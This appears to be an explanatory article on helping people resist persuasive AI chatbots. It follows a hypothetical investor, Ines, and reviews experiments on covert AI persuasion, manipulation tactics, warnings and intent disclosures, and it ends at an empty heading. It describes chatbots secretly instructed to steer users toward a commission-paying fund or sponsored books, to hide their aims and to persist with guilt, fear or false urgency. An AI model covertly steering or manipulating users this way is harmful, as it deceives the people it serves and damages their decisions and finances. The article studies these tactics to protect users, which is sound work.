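# How to advise people to resist a persuasive AI without the advice backfiring

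## What does it mean to resist a persuasive AI, and how can advice backfire?

Resistance to persuasion is the ability to keep a belief or stick to a decision while someone else tries to change it. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with speeches, advertisements and leaflets. Chatbots are a new kind of persuader. They run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce their own), and people change their minds during long conversations with them about money, health, politics and private troubles. This is often good, but a chatbot may be working for someone other than its user, such as a seller who earns a commission, a political campaign or a criminal.

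Banks, schools, public agencies and worried relatives can try to prepare people to talk with a persuasive AI by warning them, teaching them the tricks it may use or telling them when to end the conversation. Some of this advice has no effect, and some leaves people worse off than if they had received none.

### An adviser with a hidden goal

Suppose Ines has saved $20,000 and wants to invest it for twenty years. She is choosing between two funds that hold nearly the same shares, but one charges 0.2 percent a year and the other 1.5 percent. If both grow by 5 percent a year before fees, she ends up with about $51,000 in the cheap fund or about $40,000 in the expensive one. She asks the chatbot in an investment app which fund to choose. The chatbot presents itself as neutral, but the app's owner earns a commission on the expensive fund and has instructed the chatbot to steer savers towards it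 without mentioning the commission.

The chatbot can promote the expensive fund without saying anything false. It can point out that the fund did well last year and that the fee comes to less than a dollar a day, which is true in the first year. When Ines objects that 1.5 percent is a lot, it has a reply, and if she says she will think about it, it sends her a friendly reminder the next morning.

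In a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a riskier one. Some of them then discussed the choice with a chatbot that had a covert goal of shifting the money toward one of the funds.

### Persuasion, manipulation and persistence

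Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense, which covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts instead of giving people reasons they can inspect, and so damages their decision-making. Ines can inspect last year's returns but not the commission, so she gives the chatbot's arguments the weight she would give a neutral adviser's.

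Many definitions of manipulation center on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as often covert, obscuring what the influencer intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager hides nothing, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. Some manipulation works by trickery and some by pressure, so advice that addresses one may not address the other. Telling Ines about the commission exposes the trick, but it doesn't make the tenth reminder less wearing.

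Real conversations mix fair and foul means of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. It helps to separate two kinds of harm, as Akbulut and colleagues do. Process harm lies in how the persuader treats the person, and on their account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change goes against the person's interests. If the chatbot deceives Ines and she buys the cheap fund anyway, she has suffered process harm but not outcome harm. Honest persuasion can also end badly when both sides lack an important fact.

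A persistent persuader answers every objection and returns after a refusal. In *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg lists persistence first among the advantages computers have over human persuaders. Researchers now include it in their studies of manipulative chatbots. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, counts "doubling down" as a separate strategy, in which the model refuses to concede any limit to its position after the user points out an error. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the experimenters instructed a chatbot to acknowledge a user's alternatives briefly, then explain why its own hidden choice suited the user better. Nearly the same thing happens to Ines when she mentions the cheap fund.

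Persistence is not in itself manipulation. A doctor who patiently answers each worry about an operation and raises the subject again at the next visit is persistent, but may be entirely fair. Persistence becomes pressure when the person gives in because they are tired rather than because of anything they have heard.

### Why resisting is not the same as refusing

Ines could easily become completely resistant by ignoring everything the chatbot says, but she would then ignore its good advice too. Suppose it also tells her to pay off a credit card that charges 20 percent interest before she invests anything. Ignoring that sound advice would cost her more each year on every dollar she owes than the expensive fund's fee would on every dollar she invests.

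The aim is therefore discernment, which means rejecting bad influence while still accepting good advice. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a paper on a training exercise for users, likewise argues that people need both resistance and the ability to tell malicious persuasion from helpful persuasion.

As an invented example, suppose savers follow 80 percent of a chatbot's good suggestions and 50 percent of its harmful ones. After a course on AI manipulation, they follow 50 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the harmful ones. They now resist more, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good suggestions from harmful ones. Whether they are better off depends on the stakes. They may well be if a harmful suggestion could empty a savings account and a good one is worth a few dollars.

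Discernment also requires a standard for good advice. Fees provide one for the two funds, but conversations about abortion or immigration have no such standard, so an outside judge can do little more than ask whether the persuader used honest means.

### Three bodies of research on people

Inoculation research began with the question of how to protect an existing belief from a future attack. In the early 1960s, after some American prisoners of the Korean War had chosen to stay with their captors, the psychologist William McGuire proposed exposing people in advance to a weakened form of the attack together with its refutation. Many now call this prebunking. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, name two requirements: people must already hold the desired attitude, and the message's designer must know some of the arguments they will face. Ines's case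 meets neither very well, because she has no settled view about funds and the chatbot composes its arguments as it goes.

Reactance is the urge to restore one's freedom of choice when it seems threatened, and it can lead people to do the opposite of what others tell them. People feel it as anger and a wish to argue back. Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966. Reactance may protect Ines by making her resist a pushy chatbot, but if the bank orders her to stop using the chatbot, she may resist the bank instead.

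Protecting scam victims is a more practical field, in which banks, police forces and consumer agencies work alongside researchers on how to stop people handing money to criminals, including people who have come to see the criminal as a friend, a lover or a trusted broker. A scammer who spends weeks on one victim and comes back after each refusal is the closest human counterpart to a persistent AI. The comparison is again imperfect, because scammers steal, whereas the expensive fund is a legal product that holds shares, so it would be false to warn Ines that she is facing a fraud.

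### Five ways advice can backfire

The word "backfire" has a narrow and a wide sense. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reserves it for corrections that leave people believing a false claim more than before, or more than people who saw no correction. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe and Cugelman, 2016) also includes side effects, such as when a campaign uses peer pressure to change the intended behaviour but lowers people's self-esteem. It excludes programmes that simply have no effect. The wide sense is the useful one for protective advice, which backfires whenever it leaves the person worse off than no advice would have. Ines could end up worse off in at least five ways.

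Advice may push a person further towards the persuader. Suppose Ines's bank tells customers that they must not take investment advice from chatbots. Ines has found her chatbot helpful and dislikes the message's tone. To show that the decision is hers, she puts $15,000 into the expensive fund the chatbot promotes, instead of the $10,000 she had planned. A shift in the opposite direction to the one a message was meant to produce is called a boomerang. To detect it, researchers record how savers would divide their money before and after the conversation, and compare those who received the advice with those who did not. They need the unadvised group because advice can help even when everybody moves the wrong way, as it does if advised savers shift $2,000 towards the expensive fund and unadvised savers shift $5,000. The unadvised group also guards against a statistical illusion that Swire-Thompson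 and colleagues describe. When a question measures belief poorly, people who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and in a small subgroup that change can look like a backfire.

Advice can also reassure people too much. Ines reads a short guide that says manipulative chatbots use flattery, false urgency and invented statistics. Her chatbot uses none of these, so she concludes that it is honest and stops checking the fees. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that a label may give users a false sense of understanding how the system works. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take a disclaimer about possible errors as a sign of candour. According to *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, "smart" people who think themselves immune may put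 up little resistance. Higher confidence is harmless if people also get better at detecting steering, so researchers measure both. They ask savers how sure they are that they would notice any steering, and then check whether they can name the fund the chatbot was pushing.

A third danger is that Ines stops trusting honest advice as well. Suppose a consumer organisation's chatbot, which earns no commission, recommends the cheap fund. Having learned that AI advisers hide their motives, she dismisses it. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* suggests that such errors happen because people who have just learned a set of labels for manipulation become over-vigilant and apply them to harmless material. An experiment with only a manipulative chatbot can't reveal this problem, because a saver who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Researchers need to give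 some participants an honest adviser and count how many good suggestions they take. A simpler check is to ask about trust in general, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. This can detect a general loss of trust in AI, but a saver can report the same trust as before and still reject an important good suggestion.

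Advice can also backfire by prolonging the conversation. A friend tells Ines to challenge every claim the chatbot makes, so a ten-minute chat becomes two hours, then another session the next evening. Each objection reveals what she cares about, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI system can adjust its strategy to a user's replies in real time. If she had closed the app after ten minutes, she would have met far fewer arguments, and none tailored to her. The app's logs can record the number of exchanges, the minutes of use and the return visits. Those figures mean little without her final choice, since a long conversation may be worthwhile if Ines learns how fees compound. The warning sign is advice that lengthens conversations without improving decisions.

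Lastly, Ines may come to resent the person who advised her and hide her use of the chatbot. Her brother says that only a fool would take financial tips from a machine. She drops the subject and goes on using the app. A month later the chatbot suggests moving her emergency savings into the expensive fund too, and nobody who might have objected knows about it. A questionnaire on the day of the advice would miss this harm, which arises weeks later when she tells no one about the suggestion. Researchers have to follow people up and ask whether they have told anyone about the chatbot and whom they would turn to if they had doubts. Since someone who hides the chatbot from her brother may also hide it from a researcher, it helps to have evidence besides her own answers. Researchers could offer her a free call with an independent adviser and note whether she mentions the chatbot during it. Accepting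 the call would not be enough to show that she had doubts. Akbulut and colleagues made participants a similar offer, a talk with a professional about applying their new investment plan to their own finances, and counted acceptance as a sign of commitment to the plan. Researchers would need to look at what she tells the adviser to judge whether she is seeking help or has already made up her mind.

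## How does an AI persuader differ from a human one?

Ines has dealt with salespeople, who work on commission, run out of arguments and eventually go home. Much familiar advice on resisting persuasion, such as asking hard questions or holding out until the seller gives up, suits that kind of persuader. Whether it also suits a chatbot depends on what makes chatbots persuasive and how often they have an opportunity to persuade someone.

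### AI against skilled human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading language models with people of proven persuasive skill. Each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human persuader without saying which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change in ratings that persuasion had not caused.

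The human side included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. The AI systems beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

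The AI also did better at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The two-fund experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to Ines's decision, although it had no human persuader. It was part of a set of nine studies, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, that also covered public policy and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one fund. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which covertly promoted one fund but had been instructed not to deceive anyone. Among people who had first preferred the other fund, 35 percent of those who read the cards moved most of their money into the promoted one, compared with 62 percent of those who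 talked to the chatbot. The figures for public policy were 31 and 46 percent. For health supplements, the chatbot did no better than the cards.

These results show that a conversation can be more persuasive than a page of text, but not that a chatbot is more persuasive than a human financial adviser. They also suggest that a covert goal may arouse little suspicion. When participants in the finance studies rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, the average was 3.8 on a five-point scale.

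### Where the advantage comes from

After the AI beat the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides, first by coaching the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI, read its instructions and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters used more facts but gained only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

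The AI normally produced replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the coached debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, nobody can tell from this experiment which mattered more.

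Their explanation is that the unrestricted AI can fit more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims generally changed more minds. But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation and did as well as the restricted AI.

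An earlier study also suggests that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with tens of thousands of UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction.

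Personal information mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party, added 0.43 points on average. Training for persuasion could add more. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, so a persuasive chatbot need not come from a large company.

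Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up left it less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims.

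In the debater experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Telling Ines to watch out for lies may therefore do little unless she also has a way to check what she reads.

She also can't count on the chatbot's manner to reveal its aim. Akbulut and colleagues also tested a version explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the public policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8 percent for the version that had only a covert goal. Yet it was often no more successful. In the finance task, it won over 65 percent of those who had preferred the other fund, barely more than the 62 percent for the less manipulative version. It did better at strengthening a preference that people already held, with 49 percent against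 42.

People changed their minds less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may turn to guilt because someone is already resisting. Still, they add to the concern that people given a list of pushy tactics can feel falsely safe with a polite chatbot.

### Why everyday influence is smaller

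In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

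For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose the topic partly because few Americans hold firm views on it, which should have made persuasion easier.

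Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have corresponded to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot's first problem was that it rarely mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

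Exposure explains only part of the result. The estimated effect on people whom the argument reached was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and in a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

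In an additional test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot during the first four weeks. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The chatbot could persuade people without disclosing its instruction when the conversation was about the relevant subject, which helps to show when people need advice.

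Ines brings up the subject herself when she asks which fund to buy. So does a shopper who asks for a product and gets a sponsored recommendation. Advice about resisting persuasion is likely to be most useful when people bring a decision to a chatbot or start a long conversation about one contested question. Being suspicious whenever they ask for recipes or travel plans would protect them less, and it could lead them to reject good suggestions.

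The field experiment supports those who doubt that AI persuasion will have large effects on society. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026.

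Effects also fade. When the researchers in the debater study recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect of the human persuaders. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the DeepMind studies, also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

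The sceptics' case is strongest for elections. In a separate opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers a steady loss of trust in institutions more dangerous than AI swinging election results. If that is right, exaggerated warnings about all-powerful chatbots could also do harm.

But a small average effect across a population doesn't rule out a large effect on one person's savings. People with a financial or medical decision to make often seek out the kind of conversation that a political campaign would struggle to arrange. The field experiment also didn't test a persistent persuader, because the chatbot was allowed to raise basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. AI persuasion may also be cheaper. Simon himself reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100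 for traditional campaigning.

### Comparing the two, feature by feature

The differences between human and AI persuaders should weaken some defences and strengthen others. The claims below are hypotheses, because these experiments measured how well the persuaders did without testing how well people could defend themselves.

A chatbot selling a fund can answer every objection with another fact, while a human salesperson knows only so many. This should make it less effective to rebut arguments one by one, or to train people against arguments predicted in advance. Deciding in advance how to judge the fund should work better. If Ines decides before opening the app to compare total fees over twenty years, thirty facts about last year's returns give her no reason to change that test.

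**Speed.** A 300-word reply that arrives at once leaves little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. If speed does matter, Ines can leave a message unanswered until the next day, which she can't do with a salesperson in front of her. The experiments could not show whether such a pause helps, because the software ended any conversation after four minutes of inactivity.

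**Fatigue.** A chatbot doesn't tire, so trying to wear it down should fail. Setting a time limit before the conversation should work better, because the limit doesn't depend on who tires first. An AI's stamina probably gives it an advantage only over days or weeks of repeated attempts. The human persuaders in the debater study often held several conversations in a row, and the researchers found no sign that they became less effective.

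**Memory of the user.** A good salesperson remembers regular customers, and a chatbot can keep a record of every conversation. Personal information gave only a small benefit in the *Science* study, so hiding one's age or politics may offer little protection in a single discussion. The field experiment used somewhat richer information, since participants who already used another AI system were asked to provide a summary of their preferences from it. A chatbot that has heard about someone's debts, illness and divorce for a year would know far more. In that case, starting a fresh conversation or asking a different system might help more.

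**Social pressure.** Ines might buy something from a friendly salesperson because refusing feels rude. She doesn't owe a chatbot that courtesy, so refusing it should be easier. But in the charity experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the human canvassers.

An AI's pleasantness may not affect how persuasive it is. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. When the researchers told the model to maintain a particular stance, people's opinions moved towards that stance. In nearly every conversation, the model flattered people or avoided really challenging them. This affected how they experienced the conversation but was not linked to how far their opinions moved. Advice to beware of flattery may therefore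 make people suspicious of a friendly tone without protecting them from the arguments.

**Physical presence.** A chatbot can't stand on the doorstep like a canvasser or sit at the kitchen table like a salesperson until someone signs, which should make it easier to withdraw and think. The comparison with expert persuaders may also favour the AI because it took place entirely in text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better face to face, where rapport and standing may count for more. The spoken conversations about feminism show that an AI can change opinions by voice, but not how it would compare with a person in the room.

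Closing the app takes a second and should be the easiest defence against a persuasive AI, but people don't necessarily use it. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had earned their fee after two exchanges, yet the average conversation lasted seven. In the debater study, conversations lasted about 6.5 exchanges with the AI, compared with 4.7 with the coached debaters. Telling people that they may leave is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a rule about when to leave might work better. Leaving is also harder for someone who relies on the chatbot for work or companionship, and a reminder the next morning can bring people back.

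**Number of people reached.** The canvassers in the debater study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A popular chatbot can hold more than that in a day, all under the same hidden instruction. This makes the steering easier for outsiders to detect, though it doesn't make any single conversation harder to resist. Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers begin to lean one way. Ines sees only one conversation, in which a recommendation for the expensive fund looks like a judgement about her needs. A consumer group that posed as a thousand different savers could discover that the chatbot recommends the same fund to nearly all of them.

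## Does it help to warn people that an AI will try to persuade them?

Suppose a consumer group discovers that Ines's chatbot recommends the expensive fund to nearly everyone. The group could warn her that companies can set up chatbots to persuade people, or that this one promotes the expensive fund because its owner earns a commission. Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for telling people before a conversation that a persuader will try to change their minds. An intent disclosure is a forewarning that states the particular persuader's goal. A label that only identifies the chatbot as an AI, which European law now requires, is neither.

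### What forewarning does among people

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined about four decades of forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies. One covered 17 experiments in which people received a warning, then a persuasive message, and then gave their opinion. Warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people who received the same message, and 16 of the 17 experiments found a difference in that direction. The protection was only partial, because across seven comparisons with people who received no message, warned people still moved about 0.21 standard deviations towards the persuader's position, though that estimate is less certain.

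Warnings may help because they make people think. Someone who expects an attack on their opinion can rehearse their reasons for holding it, prepare objections and read the message more critically. This would explain why the protection disappeared in three experiments when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. Warnings may also work through reactance, which can lead people to reject a message without thinking much about its subject.

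In 20 experiments from the other meta-analysis, researchers asked for people's opinions after the warning but before any message had arrived. Warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to give in agree early so that they won't feel gullible later. The results support this explanation. The early shift was large when people expected to hear from an expert (0.71) or when experimenters told them that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88). It was absent when people expected to hear from someone like themselves, and it almost disappeared when experimenters cancelled the message.

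People agreed with the expected message in advance mainly on topics they cared little about. Three experiments varied the personal stakes, for instance by saying that a university policy would take effect at once or only in several years. In these, people with a lot at stake moved away from the message before it arrived. In five of the six experiments in the review that compared high and low stakes after the message had arrived, the warning protected people better when the topic affected them personally.

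These findings are mildly encouraging for Ines, who has $20,000 at stake. They also suggest that it is unwise to emphasize how persuasive the AI is, because a warning that describes it as an expert that nearly everyone finds convincing resembles the descriptions that led people to agree early. Researchers who want to know whether a warning works should also measure opinions after the conversation, because an early shift towards the persuader may be temporary.

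The older experiments differ from a chatbot conversation in two important ways. The persuader typically delivered one prepared message, and Wood and Quinn included only warnings given within 15 minutes of it.

### An AI label compared with a stated purpose

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for the knowledge of persuaders' aims and tactics that people use to cope with persuasion. They theorised that people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. This implies that a disclosure should help when it tells people something new about the persuader's intent, and do little when the intent is obvious.

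*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared labeling a chatbot as AI with disclosing its intent to persuade. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot for two to six exchanges. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been relatively persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study. They also reused that study's most effective instructions, which told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its goal secret.

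One group received no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that they would be talking to a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the point throughout the chat. The third group's card had the same badge and text, plus the line "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". This card also named the position the chatbot would promote, revealed that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, and quoted part of its instructions. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen.

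The label made no detectable difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without it and by 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8 percent remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without a label, 98 percent said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label.

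With the intent disclosure, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. The researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. Only 79 percent of the group remembered it afterwards, and among people who took it in, the estimated reduction was about 8.6 points.

People who saw the disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they reported thinking of more objections. About 15 percent openly disagreed with it in the chat, twice the share in the other groups. They were hardly any angrier than the others, and average anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. This suggests that people resisted by thinking of objections rather than out of anger. But the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring opinions, so they can't prove that the objections caused the resistance.

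People who saw the disclosure sent slightly more messages than the unlabelled group (3.4 compared with 3.0), so it did not work by driving people away, either. Advice can backfire by prolonging a conversation, but here the group that had longer conversations was persuaded less. A persistent persuader would have had more than six exchanges to recover.

### A warning that anyone could give

An intent disclosure requires someone to know the chatbot's goal, and Ines's bank or brother probably doesn't. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that doesn't require this knowledge. It explained that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, but people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It added that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way".

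The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

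Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60 percent. The general warning alone reduced it by 46 percent. In absolute terms, warnings removed about 2 points of change on a 100-point scale, compared with nearly 7 points for the British intent disclosure. Because the model usually argued against people's first answers, some of the change may be the drift from extreme to milder answers that Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, but warnings may have removed more than 48 percent of the real persuasion.

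In the second experiment, some participants' warnings also named the side the model would take, with the words "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" or the equivalent for disagreement. This added almost nothing. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Naming the direction could still have a modest benefit, because both estimates are imprecise and the general warning's effect in this experiment was only borderline statistically significant. The added detail may also have made little difference because a chatbot that argues one side for three exchanges makes its direction plain anyway.

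The British and American results are reasonably consistent. Learning that they were talking to an AI did not help people resist it, but they resisted more once they had reason to think it might be trying to persuade them. A relative or a school can give people that reason without knowing what any particular chatbot is trying to achieve.

The warnings did not noticeably damage trust in AI. Warned people's trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 relative to unwarned people's, a difference that could easily be chance. But neither research team included a chatbot meant to help people make up their own minds, so neither could measure discernment, which is how well people distinguish such a chatbot from one trying to persuade them.

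In the British experiment, an automated check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's factual claims as accurate, so the intent disclosure halved the influence of information that was mostly true. This may have been an improvement, because a selection of true facts can still be one-sided, but the experiment can't show whether people ended up better informed. Participants who saw the disclosure also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to see the campaign penalised. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and public bodies could face the same reaction if they used chatbots to inform people and build support.

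### Two settings in which warnings did little

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly designated one in every five books shown as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when they used a chatbot with secret instructions to promote those books.

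Another group was told in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In this group 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the group that wasn't told, but the difference could be chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the warning may have helped a little but is very unlikely to have halved the chatbot's influence. The comparison is also less reliable than those in the political experiments, because the researchers tested the version with the warning about three weeks after the one without it.

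Many people seem to have noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. Participants who reported bias had to pick out the books the chatbot had favoured. Even with labels, average accuracy was only 35 percent, counting those who reported no bias as zero. The researchers then revealed the whole scheme and again offered everyone a choice between the book and a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, and the drop was the same whether or not people had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the labels identified the sponsored products but did not help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

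The chatbot's methods suggest another reason. It praised sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed more reservations about the alternatives. This is only a correlation, but it shows how a label can fall short. For example, a "Sponsored" tag beside the expensive fund would not alert Ines to a lukewarm description of the cheap one.

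The book experiment is weaker evidence about harm because the software picked the sponsored books at random. They were no worse on average than the other books, so a reader who noticed the label and still wanted a sponsored book may have lost nothing by choosing it.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied persuasion that many people would welcome. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale among people who read the standard introduction, and by 9.1 points among those who were first told that "the AI will attempt to persuade you" that the belief was untrue. The difference could be due to chance.

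The second group had only 132 people, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. It could have missed a warning that reduced the AI's effect by a quarter. But the researchers calculated a probability of at least 97 percent that an AI that announced its aim kept half or more of its effect. The announcement probably reduced the AI's effect less than the warnings in the political experiments did.

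| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | The conversation partner is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent | The chatbot's aim, method and orders to hide its aim | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand, general warning | Models can be set up to persuade and may be selective | About 8.4 points on average | About 46 percent less change |
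| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry a label | 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book | 55.5 percent |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will argue against the person's belief | 10.9 points | 9.1 points |

### Why the results differ

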